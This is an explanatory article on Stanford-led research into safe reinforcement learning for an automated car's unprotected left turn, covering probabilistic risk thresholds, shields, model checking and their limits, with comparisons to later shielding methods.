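# Safe reinforcement learning with probabilistic guarantees for autonomous driving at the Stanford Intelligent Systems Laboratory

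## The Stanford project and the concepts it builds on

Safe reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error, under restrictions that keep it from dangerous actions. Between 2018 and 2020, researchers at Stanford University, the KTH Royal Institute of Technology in Stockholm and the Honda Research Institute in California applied it to automated driving. Their standard problem was a left turn at an intersection without traffic lights. The automated car, or ego vehicle, follows a fixed path and controls only its acceleration. Another car may come from the left or the right and may turn or go straight, and a pedestrian may step onto any of three crosswalks.

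No driver can rule out that an approaching car will speed up or that a pedestrian will turn back, so a car that moves only when a collision is impossible may never move. The researchers accepted that some risk was unavoidable and tried to quantify it. A program first computes the probability that each manoeuvre will end well, and the learning agent then chooses only among manoeuvres whose probability meets a threshold set by the user.

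### The people and the papers

Maxime Bouton, the first author on each paper, was a doctoral student in Stanford's Department of Aeronautics and Astronautics. Mykel Kochenderfer, who leads the Stanford Intelligent Systems Laboratory, supervised him. Jana Tumova and Jesper Karlsson of KTH and Alireza Nakhaei and Kikuo Fujimura of Honda also contributed.

A forerunner of the project, *Belief State Planning for Autonomously Navigating Urban Intersections* (Bouton, Cosgun and Kochenderfer, 2017), planned turns at a T-junction and relied on a penalty for collisions to keep them safe. The next paper, *Decomposition Methods with Deep Corrections for Reinforcement Learning* (2018), by Bouton, Julian and colleagues, dealt with crowding by combining solutions for single road users and training a neural network to correct the result. Safety still depended on the penalty. In *Utility Decomposition for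 Planning under Uncertainty for Autonomous Driving* (2018), a summary of his doctoral plans, Bouton listed the "lack of performance and safety guarantees" as an open problem and pointed to formal methods, the mathematical techniques engineers use to verify hardware and software.

Bouton, Karlsson and colleagues introduced the risk threshold in *Reinforcement Learning with Probabilistic Guarantees for Autonomous Driving* (2019), which they presented at a 2018 workshop on safety and risk in reinforcement learning and posted online the following year. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Scene Decomposition for Navigating Complex Urban Environments* (Bouton, Nakhaei and colleagues, 2019) extended the method to many road users and to faulty sensors. *Point-Based Methods for Model Checking in Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (Bouton, Tumova and Kochenderfer, 2020) then showed how to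 compute the probabilities used in such guarantees when the agent cannot see everything. Bouton's doctoral thesis, *Safe and scalable planning under uncertainty for autonomous driving* (2020), combined this work.

The Honda Research Institute funded the 2017 paper, the scene-decomposition paper and the 2020 model-checking paper. Sweden's Wallenberg AI, Autonomous Systems and Software Program and the Swedish Research Council funded the workshop paper.

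### The left turn as a decision problem

All of these papers start from the Markov decision process (MDP), a model whose main parts are states, actions, transition probabilities and rewards. In the workshop paper by Bouton and colleagues, a state records each road user's position, speed, lane and route. The ego vehicle has four actions: brake at 4 m/s², brake at 2 m/s², hold its speed, or accelerate at 2 m/s².

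The transition probabilities describe how likely each possible next state is. The simulated pedestrian walks at 1 m/s, plus or minus a random amount of up to 1 m/s. The other car yields to pedestrians and follows priority rules, with a random amount added to its acceleration. If the pedestrian or the car is absent, it appears at the next time step with probability 0.7. "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the present state and action.

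A policy is a rule that gives an action for each state. In his thesis, Bouton explains that he wanted an algorithm to find the policy because a designer who writes the rules by hand has to foresee a vast number of situations and choose the right behaviour for each. The algorithm looks for the policy with the highest expected sum of rewards, where a discount factor γ, slightly below 1, shrinks rewards that arrive later. With γ = 0.99, a reward of 1 for completing the turn is worth 0.82 after 20 steps and 0.37 after 100, so completing the turn sooner gives a higher discounted reward even if there is no explicit penalty for waiting.

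The value function Q(s,a) is the expected discounted reward from taking action a in state s and following the policy from then on. For the best possible policy, marked with a star, the Bellman equation ties each value to those that come after it:

$$Q^*(s,a) = R(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} V(s')\, T(s,a,s'), \qquad V(s') = \max_{a'} Q^*(s',a')$$

Here R is the immediate reward, T is the probability of moving to the next state s′, and V is the value of the best action available in s′. The value of an action is therefore its immediate reward plus the discounted average value of the states it may lead to, assuming the agent acts as well as possible from then on.

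Suppose the ego vehicle is waiting at the edge of the intersection. If it accelerates, there is a 0.9 probability that the gap stays open, leading to a state worth 0.8, and a 0.1 probability that the other car speeds up, leading to a state worth −0.5. The value of accelerating is 0.99 × (0.72 − 0.05), or about 0.66. If braking is certain to lead to a state worth 0.6, its value is about 0.59, so the agent accelerates. A slow, safe turn and a fast, risky one can have the same value, so the chance of a crash cannot be determined from the 0.66 alone.

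With a modest number of states and known transition probabilities, a computer can solve the equation by value iteration, which starts from a guess and applies the right-hand side repeatedly until the values stop changing. Q-learning does not need the probabilities, because the agent learns from the results of actions it tries, usually in a simulator. In deep Q-learning, a neural network stores the values, because a continuous traffic scene has too many states for a table. After each step, the algorithm compares the network's estimate of Q(s,a) with a target, r + γ max Q(s′,a′), where r is the reward the agent received and s′ is the state it reached. It then adjusts the network's weights to reduce the squared difference. To keep training stable, the algorithm computes the target with an older copy of the network that it updates only occasionally.

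The agent also has to explore. Under the usual "ε-greedy" scheme, it takes a random action with probability ε and otherwise takes the action with the highest estimated value. Random acceleration at an intersection is dangerous, so an unrestricted agent collides during training. Nothing in the procedure limits how often the finished policy will collide either.

### What the car cannot see

An MDP assumes that the agent knows the true state. Real sensors are noisy, and buildings hide cars. A partially observable MDP (POMDP) adds a set of observations and a model of how likely each one is in each state. The agent then keeps a belief, a probability distribution over the states the world might be in, and its policy maps beliefs to actions. After taking action a and receiving observation o, it updates the belief b:

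$$b'(s') \propto O(o \mid s',a) \sum_{s} T(s,a,s')\, b(s)$$

The sum predicts where everything has moved. The factor O then weights each possibility by how likely the observation would be if that possibility were true, and rescaling makes the probabilities add up to 1.

For scene decomposition, Bouton and colleagues simulated a sensor that misses a visible road user 10% of the time and falsely reports one 10% of the time when none is in view. Suppose the prediction step puts the probability of an approaching car at 0.3, and the sensor then reports nothing. If the lane is in full view, the probability drops to about 0.05. If a building hides the lane, the sensor is equally likely to report nothing whether or not a car is there, so the probability stays at 0.3. This difference is a reason for a planner that works with beliefs to treat a hidden lane more cautiously than an empty one.

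Beliefs can also include drivers' intentions. In Bouton and colleagues' 2017 planner, the ego vehicle estimated whether each driver was holding a constant speed or a constant acceleration. The workshop paper instead assumed perfect knowledge of positions, speeds and routes.

### Two ways to ask for safety

To state a safety requirement separately from the reward, the authors used linear temporal logic (LTL), a notation for statements about sequences of events. A formula starts from labels that are true or false in each state, here "collision" and "goal". It joins them with the ordinary signs of logic, such as ¬ for "not", and with operators for time, such as G ("globally", meaning at every step) and U ("until"). Two formulas matter for the left turn:

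- G ¬collision: there is never a collision.
- ¬collision U goal: there is no collision until the ego vehicle reaches the goal.

A car that waits at the stop line forever satisfies the first formula if nothing hits it, but it fails the second, because "until" in this logic requires the car to eventually reach the goal. The first formula also applies indefinitely, while the second applies only until the ego vehicle reaches the goal, which the workshop paper places 20 m from the intersection.

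The 2020 paper by Bouton and colleagues includes examples in which a "never" requirement is trivial or impossible to satisfy. A simulated rover that must never pick up a bad rock can succeed by picking up no rocks. A robot on a slippery grid, which reaches its intended cell only 70% of the time, will eventually slide into a forbidden cell under any policy. Yet the same robot can visit two target cells while avoiding the forbidden one with probability at least 0.90. Bouton and colleagues chose the "until" formula for the left turn.

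Each drive either satisfies a formula or does not. Because traffic is random, a policy satisfies the formula with some probability, which an algorithm called a model checker computes from the MDP. A drive fails the "until" formula if the car crashes before reaching the goal or never reaches it, so the probability of a crash on the way is at most the probability of failure.

### The trouble with collision penalties

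The usual alternative is to subtract points for a crash. In the 2017 planner, a completed turn earned 100 points, a collision lost 2,000, and each decision, made every quarter of a second, lost about 5. Its designers chose these values to keep the outcomes orders of magnitude apart. Ignoring discounting, though, an extra percentage point of collision risk lowers the expected score by roughly 21 points and an extra second of delay lowers it by roughly 20, so the planner should be about indifferent between them. The penalty determines how much collision risk the planner will accept to save a given amount of time. The total risk the car takes depends on how often traffic lets it save time by accepting more risk, and the designer can learn that only by running simulations.

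Bouton and colleagues ran a thousand simulations of each type of turn. Their planner had no collisions on right turns, but on left turns it collided in 0.2% of runs and completed the turn in 99.0%. A simple rule of going once the nearest car was more than 4.5 seconds away completed every left turn without a collision and took only 0.4 seconds longer on average. The penalty may not be the main cause of the planner's collisions. The researchers suspected their traffic model, whose predictions of other cars' positions 2.5 seconds ahead were off by an average of 2.15 m. A formal requirement checked against the same model would have been subject to the same error. Simulations without collisions are also weaker evidence of safety than they seem, because a policy that crashes on average once in a thousand turns has a 37% chance of getting through a thousand runs without a crash.

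In the workshop paper, Bouton and colleagues trained ordinary deep Q-learning agents with a reward of 1 for reaching the goal and collision penalties between 1 and 5. With a penalty of 5, the ego vehicle stayed at its starting position. The penalised policy they report for the scene with one car and one pedestrian collided in 0.96% of 10,000 simulated turns.

The car's failure to move is a little surprising. Ignoring delay, a penalty of 5 makes crossing better than staying put whenever the chance of a collision is below one in six, and there must have been much safer gaps. The most likely explanation is that an agent that accelerates at random during training crashes often, so it can learn to stay still before it learns to cross. Lowering the break-even point to one in 10,000 would require a penalty of 9,999, but a far smaller penalty had already stopped the car.

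Penalties can still produce careful driving. In the deep-corrections paper, Bouton and colleagues used a reward of 1 and a penalty of 1 at a partly hidden crosswalk. They searched over many training settings and found policies with no collisions in a thousand runs, but they had to generate the policies first and then pick out the safe ones.

### The trouble with deterministic shields

A shield is any mechanism that blocks or replaces an agent's unsafe actions. Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, built their shield from a simplified model of the environment that lists what can happen next but gives no probabilities. An algorithm treats the environment as an opponent in a game and allows an action only if the agent can still avoid every error afterwards, whatever the opponent does.

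One of their examples is a 100-litre water tank whose inflow valve, once open, must stay open for three seconds and may let in 2 litres a second. The shield forbids opening the valve when the level is above 93 litres, since the tank would overflow if nobody drew water. This caution restricts the tank's operation very little. At an intersection, however, the opponent controls every other road user and can send a car or a pedestrian into the ego vehicle's path at the worst moment. Bouton and colleagues warned that under high uncertainty, hard constraints of this kind can leave the agent with no permissible action.

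A designer can make the shield less restrictive by leaving reckless behaviour out of the model, but the guarantee then lapses as soon as a real driver does what the model excludes. A model without probabilities allows no middle course, because it must either treat a one-in-a-million swerve as fully possible or ignore it. The authors were also dissatisfied with shields made of hand-written rules, such as one that other researchers had built for lane changes, because these rely on ad hoc knowledge of a particular situation.

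Jansen, Könighofer and colleagues (2018) independently reached much the same view in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields*. They noted that shields had succeeded in deterministic settings, but that when chance plays a part, there may be no policy that meets an absolute safety requirement. Heck, Macák and colleagues (2026) make a similar criticism in *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs*, observing that a classical shield blocks any action that could lead to a bad state, however small the probability, and so may block most actions. They also credit classical shields with guaranteeing safety within their model and never interfering with an agent that already meets the absolute requirement.

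## How a risk threshold limits what the learning agent may do

Before the agent in the workshop paper began to learn, Bouton and colleagues calculated a success probability P_S(s,a) for every action in every state. This is the probability that the ego vehicle reaches the goal without a collision if it takes action a in state s and then chooses the actions that maximize that probability for the rest of the drive.

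### Putting the intersection on a grid

Positions and speeds vary continuously, but the calculation needs a finite list of states. The researchers therefore placed grid points every 2 m along each path and spaced speeds 2 m/s apart for vehicles and 1 m/s apart for pedestrians. With lanes and routes included, this gives 204 possible states for the ego vehicle, 793 for the other car and 145 for the pedestrian.

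A state of the whole scene combines one entry from each list, so the number of possible states is the product of the lists' lengths. The ego vehicle and a pedestrian have 29,580 joint states, the ego vehicle and another car have 161,772, and all three together have about 23.5 million. The researchers solved the two smaller problems but not the largest, which affected how they handled a scene with both a car and a pedestrian.

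### Computing the success probability

The method is value iteration again, with a different starting point and no rewards. Goal states start at 1 and all other states start at 0. The computer then applies this update to every state and action, over and over:

$$P_S^{(k+1)}(s,a) = \sum_{s'} \Pr(s' \mid s,a)\, \max_{a'} P_S^{(k)}(s',a')$$

Goal states stay at 1 and collision states stay at 0 because the drive ends there. After k updates, the result is the highest probability of reaching the goal safely within k steps. There is no discount factor, so a long wait does not lower the result.

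Suppose the ego vehicle is stopped at the edge of the intersection, and the lane either has another car near or is clear. If the ego vehicle goes while a car is near, it reaches the goal with probability 0.90 and otherwise crashes. If it goes while the lane is clear, the probability of reaching the goal is 0.99. Waiting carries no risk, and at the next step the lane is equally likely to be clear or to have a car near.

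| Update | Car near: go | Car near: wait | Lane clear: go | Lane clear: wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.90 | 0 | 0.99 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.90 | 0.945 | 0.99 | 0.945 |
| 3 | 0.90 | 0.9675 | 0.99 | 0.9675 |
| Limit | 0.90 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.99 |

After the first update, waiting still has a value of 0, because the agent cannot reach the goal in one step if it waits. The second update raises the value of waiting to 0.5 × 0.99 + 0.5 × 0.90 = 0.945, which is higher than the 0.90 for going while the other car is near. In the third update, the best value with the other car near is now 0.945, so the value of waiting rises to 0.5 × 0.99 + 0.5 × 0.945 = 0.9675. Each further update halves the distance to the final value of 0.99.

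Starting the values at 0 matters. If every state except a collision started at 1, waiting would keep a value of 1 forever because it would lead only to states worth 1. A car that never moved would then be treated as having completed its turn. *Monte Carlo Tree Search for Verifying Reachability in Markov Decision Processes* (2018) describes this problem in general MDPs, where iterating down from 1 often yields only the trivial bound of 1.

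Iterating up from 0 gives no clear point at which to stop. According to *Learning Algorithms for Verification of Markov Decision Processes* (2024), standard value iteration in popular model checkers long produced only lower bounds, with no sound rule for stopping. Bouton and colleagues ran their algorithm "until convergence" and did not give a tolerance. Stopping too early makes an action look less safe than it is, so it may exclude an action that meets the threshold but will not admit one that fails it. This error can still matter when the threshold is strict. In the example, the value for waiting takes eleven updates to come within 0.0001 of its final value.

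### Which actions are acceptable

The user chooses a safety threshold λ, and the acceptable actions in state s are those whose success probability exceeds it:

$$\text{Act}(s) = \{a \mid P_S(s,a) > \lambda\}$$

In the example, with λ = 0.95, the ego vehicle must wait while the car is near but may go or wait once the lane is clear. Lowering λ to 0.85 allows both actions in both states, and raising it to 0.995 leaves no acceptable action in either.

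For the left turn, Bouton and colleagues set λ at 0.9999. An acceptable action therefore leaves less than a one-in-10,000 chance of failure if the ego vehicle follows the safest policy afterwards. The learning agent may follow a different policy, so the threshold alone does not bound the risk of a whole drive.

Other probabilistic shields use a relative test. Heck and colleagues describe a common type that compares an action's risk with the lowest risk available in the same state. If the permitted ratio is two, this shield blocks an action with a risk of 0.003 when the safest alternative has a risk of 0.001, but allows one with a risk of 0.3 when the safest has 0.2. An absolute threshold is easier to interpret, but it can rule out every action, while a relative test always leaves the agent at least one permitted action.

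This can happen even to an agent that has taken only acceptable actions, because P_S is an average over what might come next. Suppose an action leads with probability 0.999 to a state where success is certain, and with probability 0.001 to a state where the best remaining action succeeds 95% of the time. The first action's success probability is 0.99995, which passes the threshold. But one time in a thousand, the agent reaches the second state, where no action passes. It then follows the safest policy, taking the action with the highest P_S.

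*Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Brorholt, Galesloot and colleagues, 2026) uses the same two-part rule. If any actions meet the risk threshold, the agent may choose only from those. Otherwise, it may take any action within a fixed margin of the safest one. With a margin of zero, this fallback is the same as Bouton and colleagues'. The newer method estimates the transition probabilities while the agent learns, whereas the Stanford method needs them in advance.

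The two groups also treat time differently. Brorholt and colleagues count only violations within a fixed number of steps. Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues (2025) explain in *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* that such limits are common because, given unlimited time, an event that always has some small probability will eventually happen. Bouton and colleagues set no time limit, but their "until" formula counts only violations that occur before the ego vehicle reaches the goal.

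### Learning within the limit

Training uses deep Q-learning with a modified form of ε-greedy exploration. At each step:

1. The program looks up P_S for the four accelerations and keeps those above λ.
2. If none remain, the ego vehicle takes the action with the highest P_S.
3. Otherwise, with probability ε, it takes a random acceptable action. The rest of the time it takes the acceptable action with the highest learned value Q.

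The finished policy follows the same procedure without the random actions. Könighofer and colleagues call this pre-shielding, because the agent receives a list of permitted actions before it chooses. In post-shielding, the agent chooses first and the shield replaces any action that isn't permitted. This can interfere with learning, because the agent may attribute the replacement's reward to its own choice.

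The simulated cars and pedestrians move continuously, so they rarely fall exactly on a grid point. The program therefore interpolates P_S by averaging its values at the surrounding grid points, with more weight on nearer ones. For example, a car at 11 m travelling at 4.5 m/s lies between the grid points at 10 and 12 m, and between those at 4 and 6 m/s. The two points at 4 m/s each get a weight of 0.375, and the two at 6 m/s each get 0.125. If an action has a success probability of 1 at three of these points and 0.9996 at one of the faster two, the average is 0.99995. The action is acceptable, although its success probability is below the threshold at one of the four points. Bouton and colleagues suggested compensating for such errors with a stricter threshold, but did not work out how much stricter it should be.

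The neural network that stores Q is small, with three layers of 32 nodes. The researchers trained it for one million steps and took the other settings from their earlier work on deep corrections. Since the agent avoids dangerous states, the network never learns accurate values for them. The researchers argue that this does no harm, because the fallback in those states uses P_S, not Q.

The learning target contains the highest Q-value in the next state, but they do not say whether that maximum covers all four actions or only the acceptable ones. If it covers all four, a wrong value estimate for an action the agent has never been allowed to try could distort the values of permitted actions. This would affect how quickly the car crosses, but not which actions pass the threshold.

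### What remains for the reward to do

In the small example, waiting is always acceptable when λ is 0.95, so under the threshold alone the car could wait at the line forever. The reward has to give the car a reason to move, and a reward of 1 at the goal is enough when future rewards are discounted.

The designer no longer has to weigh danger against time in a single number. The constrained agent only has to learn which acceptable action gets it to the goal soonest. In the workshop paper, the agent's reward still included a collision penalty, but the agent never incurred it because it had no collisions in training. In the scene-decomposition paper, Bouton and colleagues removed the penalty and kept only the reward for reaching the goal.

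Removing dangerous actions can also speed up learning. Könighofer and colleagues trained a simulated drone to deliver packages between buildings in gusty wind, with limits of 0%, 3% and 5% on the risk of a crash within 20 steps. The agents with limits of 3% and 5% learned faster and earned more reward than both the unshielded agent and the zero-risk agent, which took a long detour around the buildings. The researchers caution that a shield can slow learning in other cases, because an agent may learn something useful from unsafe states.

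At the intersection, however, Bouton and colleagues found that a constrained agent accumulated as much reward as an unconstrained one. They trained both agents on the same reward, which was 1 for reaching the goal and −1 for a collision, with no penalty for time.

### The simulated intersection

When the other car turns left, it uses the time left before a collision to decide when to go. When it does not have to give way, it follows the Intelligent Driver Model, a standard formula for how drivers adjust their speed to the car ahead. At each step the simulator adds −1, 0 or 1 m/s² to the car's acceleration, with equal probability. The pedestrian does not react to traffic, and new cars and pedestrians enter at random speeds. The group's public software package, *AutomotivePOMDPs*, includes a T-intersection of this kind, with crosswalks and a steady flow of traffic.

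The researchers compared four policies. "Safe RL" is the constrained agent. "RL" is an ordinary deep Q-learning agent with a collision penalty. The rule-based policy is handwritten and resembles the other car's policy. "Safe random" picks an acceptable action at random at every step and does not learn.

The researchers varied the ordinary agent's collision penalty and a penalty of up to 0.05 for each action. Of the policies that were no slower on average than safe random, the safest was trained with a collision penalty of 1.5.

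### Results of 10,000 simulated turns

Each cell gives the percentage of turns that ended in a collision, followed by the average number of time steps to reach the goal.

| Policy | Pedestrian only | Car only | Car and pedestrian |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe random | 0.00% / 77.06 | 0.00% / 76.28 | 0.00% / 87.30 |
| Rule-based | 0.05% / 41.83 | 2.18% / 26.62 | 3.62% / 42.05 |
| RL | 0.63% / 22.71 | 0.20% / 14.80 | 0.96% / 22.16 |
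| Safe RL | 0.00% / 17.24 | 0.00% / 22.44 | 0.00% / 28.47 |

With both a car and a pedestrian, the ordinary agent crashed 96 times and the rule-based policy 362 times, while safe RL never crashed. Safe RL took 28% more steps than the ordinary agent and 32% fewer than the rule-based policy. The paper does not give the length of a step, but if it was half a second, as in Bouton and colleagues' deep-corrections experiments, the average turn took about 14 seconds with safe RL and 11 with the ordinary agent.

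Safe RL needed 52% more steps than ordinary RL when only a car was present, but 24% fewer when only a pedestrian was. The paper's remark that ordinary RL was the fastest is therefore wrong for the pedestrian-only scene. The paper does not explain the difference, but the collision penalty may have made the ordinary agent hesitate even when it could have crossed safely.

They also exaggerate when they say that both learned policies beat the rules on safety as well as speed. With only a pedestrian, the rules led to 5 collisions and ordinary RL to 63. The rules' poor results elsewhere are also weak evidence against handwritten policies in general. The scene-decomposition paper describes a rule-based driver that assumes an approaching car will accelerate as hard as it can, and reports that this driver never collides when it can see everything perfectly.

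Safe random checks the model checker. If acceptable actions were often dangerous, choosing among them at random should cause crashes, and there were none in 30,000 turns. The result also suggests that the agent is safe from the start of training, when its choices are still close to random. But the test is fairly easy to pass, because when all four accelerations (−4, −2, 0 and 2 m/s²) are acceptable, a random choice averages −1 m/s². The car therefore brakes more than it accelerates and spends much of its time crawling or standing. A trained agent provides a more demanding test because it looks for the earliest gap that passes the threshold. The authors acknowledge that more simulations of the trained agent might have produced collisions.

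For the busiest scene, Bouton and colleagues computed P_S separately for the ego vehicle with the other car and for the ego vehicle with the pedestrian, and allowed only actions that were acceptable in both cases. The figure of 0.9999 therefore applies to each of these smaller problems, not to the combined scene. The ego vehicle may also lose time, because neither calculation accounts for the gap that can open when the other car stops for the pedestrian.

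Sometimes the two sets have no action in common. For example, the ego vehicle may need to brake for a pedestrian ahead but also clear the intersection to avoid an approaching car. It then braked at 4 m/s² instead of following the safest policy. The researchers described hard braking as always safe in this scenario, which is plausible at the edge of the intersection, but a car that stops halfway across is still in the path of traffic. In 2019 they replaced the shortcut with a calculation for all three road users at once.

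## What the collision-risk bound guarantees and where it fails

In the workshop paper, Bouton and colleagues claim that a trained agent will satisfy its safety formula "with a user-defined confidence level". For the left turn, this would mean reaching the goal without a collision in more than 99.99% of drives. They make the same claim for training, when the agent still takes random acceptable actions.

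Checking each action individually does not limit the risk of the whole drive, even if the traffic model is perfect and the ego vehicle observes everything.

### How small risks add up

The success probability P_S assumes that the ego vehicle switches to the safest policy right after the action. The learning agent instead chooses again at the next step, where the threshold allows it the same amount of risk as before.

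Suppose the ego vehicle is at the edge of the intersection and would certainly succeed if it went now. Each step of waiting carries a 0.00005 chance of a crash and otherwise changes nothing. Waiting once and then going succeeds with probability 0.99995, so waiting is acceptable at λ = 0.9999. The calculation is the same at every later step. An agent that waits 200 times before going therefore passes the check at each step, but it crashes with probability 1 − 0.99995²⁰⁰, or about 1%, which is 100 times the permitted risk.

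A trained agent would probably go at once here, because discounting favours an early finish. But in situations where a slightly risky action saves time at every step, an agent that maximises reward will tend to keep taking it. A guarantee that depends on what the agent happens to learn is much weaker than the one the paper describes.

A weaker bound does hold on the average drop in success probability at each step. Let V(s) be the highest success probability available in state s, so that V is 1 at the goal and 0 after a collision. When the agent takes an acceptable action a, the average V of the next state is P_S(s,a), which is above λ. Since V(s) cannot exceed 1, V falls by less than 1 − λ on average. When no action is acceptable, the agent takes the safest one, and V does not fall on average.

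Now take a policy that eventually finishes every drive, in N steps on average, from a starting state with at least one acceptable action. After the first step, the average V is above λ. Each later step lowers it by less than 1 − λ. At the end of the drive V is either 1 or 0, so its average is the policy's success probability. Hence:

$$\Pr(\text{failure}) < N(1-\lambda)$$

In the scene with one other car, the trained agent took 22.44 steps on average. With λ = 0.9999, the bound for a drive of this length is about 0.22% rather than 0.01%. The true risk may be far lower, since many acceptable actions carry much less risk than the threshold allows. Lowering the bound to 0.01% would require a λ of about 0.9999955. A stricter threshold may also make the car wait longer, which would increase N and require a still higher λ.

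The policy must also finish, because a car that waits forever at no risk can pass every check without ever satisfying the "until" formula.

The unlimited look-ahead in P_S does prevent a related failure, because P_S counts a collision however late it occurs. In one test by Brorholt and colleagues, an agent chose between a safe road and a more rewarding but risky one, each 100 steps long. When their shield had a look-ahead of 75 steps or fewer, the agent took the risky road and 40.1% of its runs were unsafe. With a look-ahead of 100 steps or more, it took the safe road.

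### A risk budget for the whole drive

One repair is to keep account of the risk the agent has already taken. Hamel-De le Court, Belardinelli and Goodall (2025), in *Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, add a number q to each state: the largest probability of reaching an unsafe state that the agent may still incur. Along with each action, the agent chooses a new budget q(s′) for every state that might come next. The shield imposes two conditions:

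$$\sum_{s'} \Pr(s' \mid s,a)\, q(s') \le q, \qquad q(s') \ge \beta(s')$$

Here β(s′) is an upper estimate of the lowest risk achievable from s′. The agent may give one possible future a larger budget only if it gives others less. An unsafe state has β = 1, so any chance of landing in one uses part of the budget. The researchers prove that the probability of ever reaching an unsafe state is at most the starting budget, both during and after training.

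In the waiting example, a starting budget of 0.0001 allows two waits. The first leaves about 0.00005 and the second uses almost all of that, so the ego vehicle must then go.

Ordinary value iteration approaches β, the lowest achievable risk, from below, so stopping early would underestimate the risk. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues therefore use a variant that also computes an upper bound. In Bouton and colleagues' calculation, stopping early would overestimate the risk.

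The budget enlarges the learning problem because the agent must choose budgets as well as actions. In tests on a media-streaming task, several grid worlds and a version of Pac-Man with more than 100,000 states, the shielded agent stayed within its limit throughout training. It learned somewhat more slowly than an unshielded agent in most of these tests, and much more slowly when it had to find a detour around lava. The guarantee covers only the avoidance of unsafe states, so a car that waited forever would still satisfy it if waiting carried no risk.

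The method also requires the transition probabilities that matter for safety, as the Stanford method does. *PROSH* (Hamel-De le Court, Ohlmann and Belardinelli, 2025) drops this requirement and has the agent learn an estimate of future cost instead, so its limit on expected cost during training is only as reliable as that estimate.

### Why no shield can allow every safe policy

Heck and colleagues prove that for any risk limit strictly between 0 and 1, there are problems in which no shield can both guarantee the limit and never interfere with a policy that already respects it. Classical shields achieve both when the permitted risk is zero.

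In their example, an agent chooses between a safe action and one that certainly fails after a fair coin toss, and the permitted risk is 50%. A policy that fails only after heads has a total risk of 50%, so it is allowed, as is a policy that fails only after tails. A shield that never interferes with either policy must allow the failing action after both heads and tails. It therefore also allows a third policy that chooses the failing action after either result and always fails. This happens because the shield allows or blocks each action without information about what the agent would have done if the coin had landed the other way.

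The risk budget avoids this difficulty by giving the shield more information. Before the toss, the agent must divide its budget between heads and tails, and the shield can enforce that division. The proof concerns shields that receive only the history and the agent's proposed action.

Heck and colleagues criticize existing probabilistic shields that use relative thresholds. Bouton and colleagues use an absolute threshold, but numbers from another example in the 2026 paper show that it has the same basic fault. An agent makes two decisions, each of which can add a 10% risk of failure or none, and then faces an unavoidable 10% risk. The limit for the whole run is 20%. If the agent takes one risky action and otherwise acts safely, it fails with probability 0.19, so each risky action passes an absolute check on its own. If it takes both, it fails with probability 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.19 = 0.271, which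 exceeds the limit.

The absolute threshold also blocks some safe policies. In the coin-toss problem, it forbids the failing action after both heads and tails, even for an agent that would use it only after heads. It therefore has neither of the two properties that Heck and colleagues prove incompatible.

The absolute threshold still has one advantage over a relative test, which is that it keeps the total risk below N(1 − λ). A relative test with a permitted ratio of two can let the lowest achievable risk double at every step and grow from 0.0001 to 0.1 in ten steps.

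In a simulated power-management problem with a 1% limit, Heck and colleagues found that a relative shield based on differences in risk blocked nothing, and a greedy agent failed with probability 0.479. Their new shield, which adds permissions one at a time and checks the total before each addition, kept the failure rate at about 1% while still allowing 79% of the agent's choices. They did not test an absolute threshold, so their experiments don't show how far one would exceed the limit in practice.

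### Errors in the traffic model and the grid

The analysis so far assumes that the transition probabilities are correct. Bouton and colleagues acknowledge that the result holds on real roads only if the model is conservative, meaning that its errors overstate the danger.

Their traffic model does not clearly meet this condition. The simulated driver always yields to a pedestrian who is crossing, and the simulated pedestrian never turns back. The computed risk excludes any behaviour that the model leaves out. If a real driver failed to yield in one drive in 1,000, and a tenth of those drives ended in a collision with the ego vehicle, the risk from these collisions alone would equal the permitted risk of one in 10,000.

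It is also hard to say which model is the conservative one. A faster car is more dangerous if the ego vehicle pulls out in front of it, but a slower one may still be in the way when the ego vehicle expects the lane to be clear. Wang and Althoff similarly argue in *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Automated Vehicles via Online Reachability Analysis* that simple worst-case assumptions work only where moving towards one extreme always makes matters worse, which is not true of a vehicle's sideways motion.

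Bouton and colleagues propose a stricter threshold to offset the error from the grid. The waiting argument shows how much error the threshold would have to offset. If interpolation can make an action's success probability exceed the average value of the states it leads to by up to ε, the bound for the whole drive becomes N(1 − λ + ε). With an ε of 0.001, a drive of 22.44 steps would have a bound of about 2.5%, most of it from the grid error.

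The proposed remedy is to raise λ by the error ε, which would cancel the effect. But λ is already 0.9999, so this works only if ε is smaller than the permitted risk of 0.0001. Otherwise the threshold reaches 1 and no action can pass. An error that small seems unlikely with grid points 2 m and 2 m/s apart.

Another approach uses no probabilities. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Urban Driving using Invariably Safe Braking Sets*, Krasowski, Zhang and Althoff compute every position that another vehicle could reach and allow a manoeuvre only if the ego vehicle can follow it with an emergency manoeuvre that avoids all those positions. The emergency manoeuvre is either full braking, or full acceleration out of the intersection and then braking.

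They tested this on recorded traffic from three intersections in Aachen, Germany, leaving out pedestrians and cyclists. The shielded agent caused no collisions but reached its goal in only 25% to 30% of the test scenarios. The unshielded agent reached it in 44% to 75% and collided in 1.4% to 7.2%. The researchers attribute the low completion rate mainly to cautious settings and expect that adding traffic rules to the prediction would help. The result supports Bouton and colleagues' original complaint that hard constraints can restrict a car's actions too much.

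Worst-case methods also rely on assumptions. Wang and Althoff predict all movements that comply with traffic rules. When they ran their safety layer with random actions on recorded highway traffic, 11.5% of the scenarios ended in a collision that they attribute to another vehicle. Some of these collisions are probably artefacts of using recorded traffic, since the recorded cars cannot brake for the ego vehicle.

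In their survey of earlier work, Wang and Althoff describe the workshop paper and the scene-decomposition paper as offering a guarantee "with a certain probability" but no explicit prediction of other road users. Both descriptions need qualifying, because the probability in the guarantee is not the λ that the user sets, and the transition probabilities are a prediction, although a fixed one.

A designer can also estimate the probabilities from experience. Brorholt and colleagues assume the agent knows which transitions are possible but not how likely they are. As data come in, their method puts an interval around each probability, and the cautious version of their shield uses the worst values in those intervals.

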